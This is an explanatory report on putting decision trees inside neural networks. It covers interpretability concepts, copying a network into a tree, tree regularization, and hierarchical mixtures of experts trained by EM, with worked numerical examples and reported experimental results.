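# Tree-structured decisions inside neural networks: what they add to interpretability, and their origin in hierarchical mixtures of experts

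## Decision trees, neural networks and what it means to explain a prediction

A decision tree reaches its output through a sequence of branching decisions, each of which narrows the possible outputs. A neural network computes its output through layers of arithmetic, using numbers adjusted during training. People can usually follow a small tree but usually not a network, though networks tend to predict better, especially on images, sound and text. Researchers have been combining the two since about 1990. In some of the resulting models, the network's layers compute features of the input, and a tree turns those features into a prediction. The usual argument for these models is that the tree makes the network easier to understand. Judging that argument requires some vocabulary from both fields and some care about what "understand" means.

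### One small tree

Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, gives a decision tree, fitted to simulated data, for approving or denying credit at a bank. Suppose an applicant is 40, has no loan with the bank and has a balance of 12,000. The tree first checks whether the applicant already has a loan there, which would lead directly to a denial. This applicant has none, so the tree next checks whether the balance is at least 10,354.5. It is, so the tree checks whether the applicant is older than 26.5, and then approves the credit. With a balance of 9,000, the same person would have been denied at the second decision, before the tree checked age.

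The points where the tree branches are its split nodes, and the topmost one is the root. The end points, which supply the predictions, are its leaves. Depth is the number of decisions on the longest path, so the credit tree has three split nodes, four leaves and a depth of three. Every possible applicant lands in exactly one leaf. The tree therefore cuts the space of inputs into regions, one per leaf, and gives a fixed answer in each:

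t(x) = Σ λ_l · 1[x ∈ R_l]

The sum runs over the leaves, R_l is the region of leaf l, λ_l is that leaf's answer, and the bracket equals 1 if the input x lies in R_l and 0 otherwise.

All three splits in the credit tree compare one variable with a threshold. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of several variables, such as 0.3 times the balance plus 200 times the age, with a threshold. Oblique trees can need fewer levels, but their splits are harder to put into words and there are vastly more of them to choose from. *CART-ELC* (2025) gives an upper bound of 2^m · C(n, m) on the number of ways an oblique split can divide n examples with m variables, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to pick m things out of n. For 1,000 examples and ten variables, this bound is roughly 10^26, compared with at most 9,990 single-variable splits.

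Most tree-growing algorithms are greedy, meaning that they pick the split that looks best at each step and never revisit it. CART, a widely used algorithm from 1984, scores a group of examples by its Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class proportions and equals zero when all the examples belong to one class. Marton works through an invented set of 20 Titanic passengers, of whom 7 survived, so the impurity at the root is 1 − 0.35² − 0.65² = 0.455. Splitting at age 18.5 separates four younger passengers, three of whom survived, from sixteen older ones, four of whom survived. Both groups have an impurity of 0.375. No other split lowers impurity more, so CART picks this one and repeats the procedure inside each group.

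The finished tree classifies 85% of the passengers correctly. A tree built by looking one split further ahead before each choice reaches 90%, though Marton designed the data to bring out such differences. Finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, meaning that no fast general method is known. Greedy algorithms are not guaranteed to find it, as scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* guide notes.

A common remedy for the weakness of single trees is to average the predictions of many trees, which together are called a forest. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduces randomness into how each tree is grown, and shows that the forest's error depends on how good the individual trees are and how strongly they correlate. A forest is harder to interpret than a single tree because a prediction from a hundred trees depends on a hundred paths.

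### As much of a neural network as a tree needs

Neural networks, like oblique splits, use weighted sums. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function φ. For a whole layer, this is a_l = φ(W_l a_(l−1) + b_l), where the matrix W_l contains the weights and b_l the biases. The units' outputs are the network's features, which are learned in training rather than chosen by an engineer.

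The last layer of a classifier is usually linear and computes one weighted sum per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With only two options, a single score z is enough, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns it into the probability of one of them, so a score of 0 gives 0.5 and a score of 2 gives about 0.88. Applying a sigmoid to an oblique split gives each branch a probability, whereas a threshold selects one branch.

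Entropy measures how uncertain the class is, given such a set of probabilities. It equals −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. Some tree-growing algorithms use it in place of Gini impurity.

Training starts from a loss, a number that is high when the predictions are bad. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which for a single example with a known label is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. With the three probabilities above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change with a tiny change in each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes these rates of change efficiently by applying the chain rule backwards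 through the layers from the output.

Gradient descent does not work on ordinary trees. Shifting the credit tree's balance threshold by one cent almost certainly changes no applicant's outcome, so the slope is zero and gives no direction for adjusting the threshold. Using probabilities at the splits solves this problem, because they change slightly whenever a weight does.

A trained neural network is hard to interpret even though every weight in it can be inspected. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trace the difficulty to the middle layers. One can work out what activates a unit in the first hidden layer, and how a unit in the last hidden layer affects the output. For the units in between, both causes and effects are hard to describe in meaningful terms. A network also spreads its information over many units, so what one active unit contributes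 depends on the activity of all the others in its layer. Finally, networks rely on a very large number of weak regularities in the data, and nothing in the network distinguishes the real ones from accidents of the training sample.

They argue that a tree is easy to explain because its prediction depends on a short sequence of decisions, each made directly on the input. The second part of this argument may not hold for a tree inside a neural network, because that tree makes its decisions on the network's features, which are hard to interpret.

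### Three senses of "interpretable"

People who call trees interpretable may mean different things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished three kinds of transparency that the literature had treated as one, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still classifies models by them.

Simulatability means that a person can take in the whole model at once and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation from input to prediction. The credit tree is easily simulatable. Lipton points out that the term is ambiguous for larger trees, because the size of a tree can grow much faster than the length of a path through it. A full binary tree of depth 20 has over a million leaves but needs only 20 decisions per input, so a person can check any single prediction by hand without understanding the model as a whole. Lipton concludes that trees are not intrinsically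 interpretable, and that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* therefore limits the depth of its standard trees before counting them as simulatable.

Decomposability means that each part of the model has a meaning that can be stated in words. For example, a split node might correspond to "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This requires the inputs themselves to be meaningful, and Lipton notes that heavily engineered or anonymous features do not meet this requirement.

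Algorithmic transparency is the least consistently defined of the three. Lipton applies it to the learning algorithm. For example, we can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, but we can't prove this for deep networks. Later authors often apply the term to the trained model instead. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) defines it as the user's ability to understand the process by which the model gets from input to output. If that only means that the user can inspect the process, it is a weak requirement, since a network with published weights would meet it.

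The same survey treats the three as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable. That seems wrong for trees on learned features. Suppose a tree has two splits, "feature 17 above 0.3" and "feature 402 above 1.1". Anyone given the feature values could easily work through the tree by hand, but no one could say what either split tests for. A tree at the end of a network can therefore be simulatable without being decomposable, and much of the dispute over such models is about which of the two properties their designers have achieved.

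### Three ways to bring a tree to a network

A researcher who wants a tree's clarity and a network's accuracy can train the network first and then fit a tree to its outputs. The researcher can also train the network so that a small tree can imitate it, or make the tree part of the model, so that the tree computes the prediction. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), who survey three decades of such work, likewise distinguish methods that keep tree and network separate from hybrids that merge them.

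A copy's usefulness depends on its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it makes the same prediction as the network. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes measuring fidelity with the same formulas as accuracy, but with the network's outputs in place of the true labels.

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, the classic copying method from the 1990s, as a way to get readable descriptions out of any trained network. TREPAN treats the network as an oracle that can label any input. It grows the tree at the node with the most room for improvement, measured as the estimated share of inputs that reach the node times the share of those on which the tree and network still disagree. An ordinary tree runs short of data towards the bottom, but TREPAN generates artificial inputs that satisfy all the decisions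 leading to a node and has the network label them, so each split uses at least 1,000 examples. Each split tests whether at least m of n conditions hold, and the experiments limited trees to 15 split nodes.

Craven and Shavlik tried this on four data sets, using networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 units. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard greedy algorithm that learns from the data without any network.

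| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The copies beat the trees grown from the data alone, and they were smaller. For protein-coding DNA, they averaged 10 split nodes, compared with 155. In the promoter row, however, the tree matches the true answer on 87.6% of test examples but matches the network it was meant to explain on only 85.7%. These networks were also small, and Li and colleagues judge that ordinary trees are not expressive enough to copy deep ones.

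Tree regularization acts earlier, during training. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, added a penalty to the loss that grows with the size of the tree needed to imitate the network. To compute it, they fit a tree to the network's current predictions and count how many decisions an average input passes through. Gradient descent can't use that count directly because it has no usable slope, so they trained a second, small network to estimate it from the first network's weights and used the estimate instead. They reasoned that a deep network usually has many settings of its weights that predict about equally well, so training may as well look for one that a person can follow. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, later called the attempt to squeeze an ordinary network into a simple model after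 training "somewhat ill-posed", because nothing in the network's training favored simplicity. For cases where one tree fits badly, they let human experts divide the inputs into regions, such as hospital units, and penalized the tree for each region separately.

The 2017 experiments included records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. When the trees imitating the networks had to be small, tree-regularized networks predicted better than networks with standard weight penalties. A sepsis specialist found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible, since it relied on measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital was odder, giving some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. Wu and colleagues took this as a clue to variables missing from the data. It might also have been an error in the tree's imitation of the network, which still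 makes the predictions however strong the penalty is. For a somewhat smaller network on the same task, tree and network agreed on only 81% of test cases, the lowest of the twelve figures Wu and colleagues reported (the highest was 93%).

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the general case against relying on imitations to explain a model. If a copy were completely faithful, the original would be unnecessary, so any copy worth keeping alongside its original must be wrong somewhere. A copy with 90% fidelity is wrong about one case in ten, and the reader may not know which. High fidelity also shows only that two models agree on the inputs tested, and they may agree for different reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so a copy could match the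 model's predictions fairly well with a rule about race, and anyone reading that rule would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

This problem does not arise when the tree itself computes the output. The early layers, or backbone, produce the features, the tree's splits act on them, and the leaves supply the prediction. Fidelity compares two models, and here there is only one, so agreement is guaranteed. (Frosst and Hinton's distilled soft tree is a borderline case, because they fitted it to a network's outputs but then used it in the network's place.) The guarantee covers only the step from features to output, not the backbone or any label that a researcher later attaches to a split.

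The rest of this report covers trees that make decisions inside the model, such as deep neural decision forests, which replace a network's last layer.

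## Hierarchical mixtures of experts

A hierarchical mixture of experts (HME) is a tree whose split nodes assign a probability to each branch and whose leaves hold small models. Michael Jordan and Robert Jacobs developed it at MIT in the early 1990s, building on an earlier design that had several small models but no tree. Interpretability was one of the motives. Jordan and Xu (1993) complained in *Convergence Results for the EM Approach to Mixtures of Experts Architectures* that a trained neural network does not always reveal the structure of a problem, whereas decision-tree algorithms often produce simple solutions that people can read. They hoped that dividing a task among several models would give networks some of that clarity, speed up training, and make it easier to build in prior knowledge.

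### One gate and several experts

When one network learns several different subtasks, a weight change that helps with one can undo progress on another, so the network learns slowly and generalizes badly. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) addresses this problem by using several separate networks, the experts, and one more network, the gate, which gives each expert a weight. Each expert computes its own output o_i from the input. The gate usually receives the same input and applies a softmax to its scores, so its weights p_i are positive and sum to one.

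The difficulty was finding a loss that makes the experts specialize. An obvious choice compares the correct output d with the weighted blend of the experts' outputs:

E = ‖d − Σ p_i o_i‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between two outputs. With this loss, each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave behind. Changing one expert therefore changes what all the others should do, and many experts end up contributing to every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead treated the gate's weights as the probabilities of picking a single expert, and minimized the negative log probability of the correct output:

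E = −log Σ p_i exp(−½‖d − o_i‖²)

Each expert now has to produce the whole output by itself. The gradient for an expert's output is its error multiplied by its share of the sum, so the closest expert learns the most from the case. If two experts have equal weights and miss the correct output by 2 and 3, their shares are 0.92 and 0.08, and their gradients have sizes 1.85 and 0.23. If the loss were the average of the two squared errors, the worse expert would get the larger gradient.

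Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on four vowels spoken by 75 people. The input for each recording was its first and second formants, which are resonant frequencies of the voice. Each expert could draw only one straight line between classes. Mixtures of four and eight experts took an average of 1,124 and 1,083 passes through the training data, while ordinary networks with 6 and 12 hidden units took 2,209 and 2,435. All of them classified 90% of the test cases correctly. In the run they plotted in detail, one expert separated one pair of similar vowels, and two others together formed the slightly curved boundary between the second pair. In every run, the gate gave practically zero weight to all but two or three experts.

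This mixture is about as readable as such models get, because all of it fits on a two-dimensional plot with meaningful axes. But in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton found on another vowel task that the way a mixture divided the task depended strongly on what information the gate received, so the division does not reflect the task alone.

### From one gate to a tree

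If it helps to divide the input space among several models, it may help to divide each region again. Jordan and Jacobs used this argument in *Hierarchies of adaptive experts* (1992) to justify replacing each expert with its own mixture of experts. Repeating this gives a tree with gates at its split nodes and experts at its leaves.

One of their tests used 200 artificial descriptions of maple, poplar, oak and birch leaves, with features such as length, color and number of lobes. Training used no species labels, since each expert only had to reproduce its input after compressing it into two hidden units. The tree had two branches with two experts each. It consistently put maple and oak on one branch and poplar and birch on the other, with one expert per species. The result is encouraging, but the case was easy because the data contained four types and the tree had exactly four experts.

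The standard version of the model comes from Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, a memo whose journal version appeared in 1994. In it, every gate and every expert is linear, apart from one fixed nonlinearity at its output. With two levels, the gate at the root computes a score v_i·x for each branch i, a weighted sum of the inputs x, and turns the scores into probabilities:

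g_i = exp(v_i·x) / Σ_k exp(v_k·x)

The gate at the end of branch i does the same with its own weights and gives probabilities g_(j|i). The expert at leaf (i, j) computes its output μ_ij from another weighted sum of the same inputs. For regression that sum is the output, and for a yes-or-no classification a sigmoid turns it into a probability. Each node then averages what comes from below, using its gate's probabilities as weights:

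μ_i = Σ_j g_(j|i) μ_ij and μ = Σ_i g_i μ_i

Multiplying this out gives each expert's output a weight of g_i · g_(j|i) in the prediction. This weight is the path probability of the expert's leaf, the product of the branch probabilities from the root to that leaf. The path probabilities of all the leaves sum to one, and a deeper tree has more factors in each product. Every input goes down every branch at once, which is soft routing. An HME also differs from the credit tree in having expert leaves instead of constant ones, so the path alone does not determine the output.

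Jordan and Jacobs also read the tree as a theory of how the data came about. For each input, some process makes a random decision at the root, then another at the next level, and the expert it reaches generates the output with some noise. The probability of an output y is therefore a mixture:

P(y | x) = Σ_i g_i Σ_j g_(j|i) P_ij(y)

Here P_ij(y) is the probability, or for regression the probability density, that expert (i, j) assigns to y. It is high when the expert's prediction is close to y. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the observed outputs, using data that do not include the decisions.

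### Why the splits are soft

Soft splits allow training by gradient descent, but Jordan and Jacobs gave a statistical reason for using them. Hard splits increase variance, which is how much the fitted model would change with a different sample. When fitting a straight line, the points farthest out affect the slope most, and each side of a hard split loses the outlying points on the other side. If the points are evenly spread and a split cuts the range in half, each side has half the points over half the range, which makes the variance of the slope eight times as large. With soft splits, data from neighboring regions still contribute to the fit.

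They made two other choices to balance bias and variance. Linear experts keep variance low but introduce bias, because a linear function may be too simple for its region. Oblique splits remove some of that bias by letting boundaries run in any direction.

The size of a gate's weights determines how soft its split is. With two branches, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid:

g_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v_1 − v_2)·x))

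The direction of v_1 − v_2 sets the orientation of the boundary, and its length sets the sharpness. For example, with a single input variable and the boundary at zero, an input of 0.5 gives the first branch a probability of 0.62 if the difference in weights is 1. If the difference is 10, the probability is 0.993, which is nearly a hard split. If it is 0, both branches get 0.5 for every input, so there is effectively no split.

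An HME for regression with all its gate weights at zero is therefore just one linear model, the average of its experts. The weights grow during training, so the splits sharpen gradually and the model becomes more complex. Jordan and Jacobs used this gradual increase in complexity to control overfitting, stopping training when the error on test data reached its minimum. Jordan and Xu described mixtures of experts as covering a continuum from models in which every expert applies equally everywhere to ordinary decision trees, whose regions do not overlap. An HME's position on this continuum strongly affects its interpretability, and the architecture alone does not determine that position.

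### One input, worked through

In one example, a tree with two levels and four leaves classifies an input. The root gives its left branch a probability of 0.6. The left node gives its left branch 0.55, and the right node gives its left branch 0.95. The four experts give probabilities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 to the correct class.

| Leaf | Path probability | Expert's probability for the correct class | Product | Responsibility |
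|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 | 0.8 | 0.216 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 | 0.2 | 0.076 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.335, which is the probability the whole tree gives to the correct class. Dividing each product by 0.335 gives the responsibilities in the last column. By Bayes' rule, a leaf's responsibility is the probability that its expert generated the output, once we know the output.

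Which leaf counts as having handled this input depends on the criterion. Leaf 3 has the highest path probability, but starting at the root and always taking the more probable branch leads to leaf 1, which has the worst expert for this input. Leaf 2 has by far the highest responsibility, but computing responsibilities requires the correct answer, so only the path probabilities are available at prediction time.

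Training uses the responsibilities to update the weights. The two left leaves have a combined responsibility of (0.033 + 0.216) / 0.335 = 0.743, but the root gave the left branch a probability of only 0.6. Gradient training changes the root's weights in proportion to the difference, 0.743 − 0.6 = 0.143, times the input, so the root will give the left branch a higher probability for similar inputs.

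The lower gates follow the same rule, except that the branch's responsibility multiplies the difference. Within the left branch, leaf 1 has 0.033 / 0.249 = 0.13 of the responsibility, but the left node gave it a probability of 0.55. The correction is 0.743 × (0.13 − 0.55) ≈ −0.31, which shifts probability towards leaf 2. The right node's correction is only about −0.02. Each expert learns from its own error multiplied by its responsibility, so expert 2 learns a lot from this example and expert 4 almost nothing.

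According to Jordan and Jacobs, this multiplication makes the tree learn coarse distinctions before fine ones. The responsibilities of experts on the same branch all include the branch's responsibility as a factor, so these experts tend to learn similar things at first and diverge once their branch is responsible for part of the data. Jordan and Jacobs thought this would make deep trees naturally resistant to overfitting, but later experiments did not support this.

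### Training by expectation-maximization

Gradient training found reasonable solutions, but Jordan and Xu report that it was not significantly faster for mixtures of experts than for ordinary networks. The 1993 paper therefore replaced it with expectation-maximization (EM), a general statistical method for models with unobserved variables. Here, the unobserved variables are labels that identify which expert generated each training output. Training would be easy if these labels were known, because each expert could be fitted separately to its own examples and each gate could be trained as an ordinary classifier that predicts the label from the input.

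EM fills in the missing labels with probabilities and improves them in rounds:

1. Using the current weights, compute every leaf's responsibility for every training example. This is the expectation step.
2. Refit each expert to all the examples, weighting each example by the expert's responsibility for it. For linear regression, this is a weighted least-squares problem with an exact solution.
3. Refit the root gate as a classifier whose targets are the responsibilities of its branches. In the worked example, the target is 0.743 left and 0.257 right instead of a definite label.
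4. Refit each lower gate in the same way, weighting each example by the responsibility of the branch that leads to the gate. Steps 2 to 4 make up the maximization step.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new weights, and stop when the fit no longer improves.

The refits are separate problems because of the function that the maximization step increases:

Q = Σ h_ij [ln g_i + ln g_(j|i) + ln P_ij(y)]

The sum runs over all training examples and leaves, and h_ij is the responsibility from step 1, held fixed. The original log likelihood takes the logarithm of a sum over leaves, which combines the weights of all the gates and experts in the same term. Q takes the logarithm of each factor separately, so each gate and expert has its own terms. Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin proved in 1977 that any increase in Q also increases the original likelihood, so no round of EM can make the fit to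 the training data worse.

Refitting a gate still takes several iterations, because a softmax has no exact least-squares solution. Jordan and Jacobs also tried an approximation that refits the gate in a single step, using least squares to fit its scores to the logarithms of the responsibilities. In *An Alternative Model for Mixtures of Experts*, Xu, Jordan and Hinton (1994) changed the form of the gate so that EM needs no step size.

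EM can still get stuck at a local maximum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. This matters for interpretability because two runs on the same data could end with different trees, each suggesting a different account of the problem. Fruytier, Mokhtari and Sanghavi (2024), in *Learning Mixtures of Experts with EM*, identified conditions under which EM converges quickly once it is near a solution, and found that it beat gradient descent in both speed and accuracy on synthetic and small real data sets. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) proves that a gradient-based form of EM reaches any loss down to a very small floor, in a number of steps that grows in inverse proportion to the target loss. The proof requires a separation condition on the mixture, which real data may not satisfy.

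### The robot arm

Jordan and Jacobs tested the method on a simulated robot arm with four joints. The model had to predict each joint's acceleration from the joints' positions, velocities and torques. The training set had 15,000 examples and the test set had 5,000. The HME was a binary tree with four levels, so it had 15 gates and 16 linear experts. They mainly compared it with an ordinary network trained by backpropagation, which had 60 hidden units and about as many weights as the HME. They measured relative error, which is the squared error divided by that of a model that always predicts the average.

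| Model | Relative error | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Single linear model | 0.31 | 1 |
| CART, one variable per split | 0.17 | – |
| CART, oblique splits | 0.13 | – |
| HME, EM with the least-squares shortcut | 0.12 | 39 |
| HME, EM | 0.10 | 35 |
| Backpropagation network | 0.09 | 5,500 |

The HME clearly beat the single linear model and the ordinary CART tree, and it came close to the network with a tiny fraction of the training passes. Five of the ten network runs failed to reach a reasonable error, and the network's figures exclude them. Both versions of the HME succeeded in all ten runs.

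Some of this advantage came from the way the network was trained. The table is for batch training, in which the weights change only after a full pass through the data. When Jordan and Jacobs updated the weights after every example instead, none of the network's runs failed, and it reached an error of 0.08 in 63 passes. The corresponding HME reached 0.12 in two passes. An HME trained by plain gradient steps reached only 0.15 and took 104 passes, so the speed came from the EM-style algorithm, not the tree. Each pass takes more computation with EM, though, because it solves a set of least-squares problems.

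Jordan and Jacobs urged caution about the differences in error. Matching models by the number of weights is rough, because a gate near the root can "pinch off" a branch by giving it almost no probability, which makes every weight below it useless. They also took each error at the lowest point of its test curve, which makes the errors of all the iteratively trained models look slightly lower. The experiment shows that a tree of linear models can approach a network's accuracy on a smooth physical problem with twelve inputs, but it does not test whether anyone could understand the tree.

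### Two displays for inspecting a tree

For that purpose, Jordan and Jacobs offered two displays, which they demonstrated on the robot-arm tree.

The histogram tree shows, at each split node, a small histogram of the branches' responsibilities for the training examples. Before training, nearly all the responsibilities are close to 0.5, because neither branch explains the data better than the other. Over 29 passes, the histograms flattened and then approached two peaks at zero and one, which Jordan and Jacobs took to mean that the splits were becoming sharp. The splits near the root formed first, which fits the earlier argument about coarse and fine distinctions. The display can reveal a pinched-off branch, since the split above it would show nearly all the examples going the other way.

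But a responsibility depends on the correct output as well as on the gate. Even if the gate is undecided about an input, the responsibilities can be near zero and one because one expert's prediction was good and the other's was terrible. Plotting the gate probabilities instead shows how sharply the tree routes a new input, since the correct output is not available when the tree routes it.

The second display, the deviance tree, shows how much each level contributes. To cut the tree at some level, they replaced each node there with a single linear model, an average of all the experts below it weighted by each expert's total path probability over the training set. They ran the test data through the shortened tree and plotted the error for each of the four accelerations. Deeper trees had much lower errors, and the right branch had higher errors than the left. A researcher could use this to decide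 how deep the tree should be, or to find the part of the input space where the model does badly.

Neither display shows what a split means. Each gate in the robot-arm tree compares a weighted sum of twelve positions, velocities and torques with a threshold. Each input has a clear physical meaning, but the weighted sum may not, so the splits may not be suitable for what Lipton calls a decomposable model, even though the inputs are.

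The tree is not easy to simulate by hand either, because soft routing uses all 1,027 of its weights (including one constant per weighted sum) for every prediction. Following only the most probable branch at each node would use four gates and one expert, or 104 weights, but the result would closely match the full prediction only when those gates give the chosen branches probabilities close to 1.

İrsoy and Alpaydın (2018), in *Dropout Regularization in Hierarchical Mixture of Experts*, visualized the nodes of trees trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each node, they averaged all the input images, weighting each image by the gate's activation for it. In a tree trained the usual way, neighboring nodes had nearly identical average images, so the splits between them had no visible meaning.

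These trees were also far too deep for the data and overfitted badly. To reduce the overfitting, İrsoy and Alpaydın randomly switched off left-hand subtrees during training, which forced the right-hand side to work without them. In a tree with 8,191 split nodes, this reduced the error on held-out digits from 3.4% to 2.41% and made the average images more varied. An average image still shows only which inputs reach a node, not what the gate responds to in them.

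### Later versions for small data sets

Overfitting also motivated the Bayesian versions of the HME. Maximum likelihood picks the single best set of weights, which can fit the noise in a small sample. A Bayesian method uses the data to narrow a prior distribution over the weights, so weights that the data barely constrain remain uncertain. The exact calculation is intractable for an HME. *Bayesian Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts* (Bishop and Svensén, 2003) uses variational inference, which looks for the closest match to the exact distribution within a simpler family. The overview chapter *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) lists several other Bayesian treatments of mixtures of experts, which draw random samples of the weights instead.

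*Hierarchical Routing Mixture of Experts* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2019) addresses a different weakness, the need to choose the tree's size in advance or prune it afterwards. Its algorithm adds branches only while they improve the fit. It also groups the data using outputs as well as inputs, which helps when similar inputs can have very different outputs. The paper's toy example is a set of points scattered along three crossing lines that can't be separated by dividing the horizontal axis alone.

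*Gaussian Process-Gated Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts* (Liu, Ajirak and Djurić, 2023) uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, to make the gates and experts nonlinear. It approximates them with weighted sums of random features, such as sines and cosines of random combinations of the inputs. The boundaries between branches can then curve, so smaller trees are enough. On one benchmark, accuracy was over 98%, compared with about 77% for a Bayesian HME.

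In their MNIST experiments, training leaves to specialize made a tree easier to read but less accurate. With the usual training objective, every leaf learned to recognize all ten digits, and Liu and colleagues call such leaves "jacks of all trades." A tree of this kind was 98.49% accurate when all the nodes shared one set of random features. A second objective encouraged each leaf to favor one digit, and accuracy with shared features fell to 97.79%. With this objective, one can label each leaf with the digit it favors and each split node with the digits below it. For example, one part of the tree separates 4s from 9s, which look alike.

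Liu and colleagues worked out these labels backwards from the leaves, and the labels describe the digits that end up in each part of the tree. The test at each node is a weighted sum of random features, which is harder to put into words than a linear gate on the original inputs. The tree's sequence of decisions became harder to follow, although its grouping of classes became easier to read.

*A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) keeps the gate simple and makes the experts readable. It extends an earlier model, which puts several shallow decision trees under one linear softmax gate, by adding two other kinds of expert. A linear support vector machine separates classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples. Quadratic discriminant analysis describes each class as a bell-shaped cloud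 of points and can draw curved boundaries. The gate then indicates which kind of model suits each region.

The only trees are inside the experts, since there is no hierarchy of gates. The training method is still recognizably Jordan and Jacobs's. It computes responsibilities, refits each expert with the responsibilities as weights, then adjusts the gate according to the difference between its probabilities and the responsibilities. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that their gate update never lowers its part of the EM objective if the step size is between 0 and 2.

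On eight real data sets, the mixed version's results were close to those of the model with only trees. It reached 95% on iris flowers, compared with 94%, and 73% on sonar signals, compared with 72%, though a random forest reached 80% on the sonar data. The share of data sent to each expert sometimes suggests that a single simple model would be enough. The support vector machine received 90% of the census records, and the decision tree received all the cases in a reinforcement-learning data set.

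Whenever one expert took more than 90% of a data set, Chatterjee and colleagues also trained that expert alone and reported the higher of the two accuracies, so some of the accuracy figures may not describe the full mixture. They acknowledge that they did not test whether people find the explanations useful. Each case counts only toward the usage share of the expert with the highest gate probability, but the prediction blends the outputs of all the experts. An expert with a gate probability of 0.4 can therefore change the answer in a case that does not count toward its share.

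## When the path through a tree explains the output

When the bank's credit tree turns down an applicant, a clerk can give the reason by reading out the decisions on the applicant's path. People who build trees into neural networks usually hope to keep this property. Their argument has four premises:

1. The output depends only on the path that the input takes.
2. The path is short.
3. The leaf at the end of the path gives a fixed answer.
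4. A person can understand each decision on the path.

If all four premises are true, the path explains the output, as it does in the credit tree. A hierarchical mixture of experts fails the first premise because its routing is soft and the third because its leaves are experts. The premise that a person can understand the decisions depends on the features they use. The other three concern only the tree, so one can test them without knowing what any split means.

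### One tree, three predictions

Soft routing gives every leaf a path probability, and Li and colleagues describe three rules for getting a prediction from a soft tree. Averaging adds up the distributions of all the leaves, weighted by their path probabilities. The most-probable-leaf rule computes every path probability and uses only the leaf with the highest. Hard routing starts at the root, takes the more probable branch at each split node, and uses the leaf it reaches.

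These rules can give three different answers for the same input. Suppose the leaves of the two-level tree worked through earlier hold constant distributions over three classes instead of experts:

| Leaf | Path probability | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.547 | 0.275 | 0.179 |

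Averaging predicts A. Leaf 3, which has the highest path probability, predicts B. Hard routing goes left twice, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.55, and reaches leaf 1, which predicts C.

An explanation of the averaged prediction has to include all three splits and all four leaves, and in a full binary tree of depth 8, 255 splits and 256 leaves. Frosst and Hinton found that averaging made their trees marginally more accurate, but they used the most probable leaf instead to avoid such long explanations. They wrote that the explanation is then just the list of splits on the path to that leaf, with the direction taken at each.

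The example shows that this list can be incomplete. Leaf 3 is on the right, although the root gives the left branch a higher probability. It has the highest path probability only because the left node divides its share almost evenly between leaves 1 and 2. If the left node gave its left branch 0.7 instead of 0.55, leaf 1 would have a path probability of 0.42 and the prediction would change from B to C, even though nothing on the path to leaf 3 had changed. A complete explanation therefore also has to show why no other leaf scored higher, which involves splits off the path.

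Only hard routing makes the first premise true by construction. Its explanation for the example has two decisions and one leaf, and changes to the right-hand node can't affect it. But hard routing treats a split of 0.55 to 0.45 as if it were certain. Li and colleagues point out that an ordinary tree can't recover from a wrong decision, whereas soft routing keeps some weight on the other branch.

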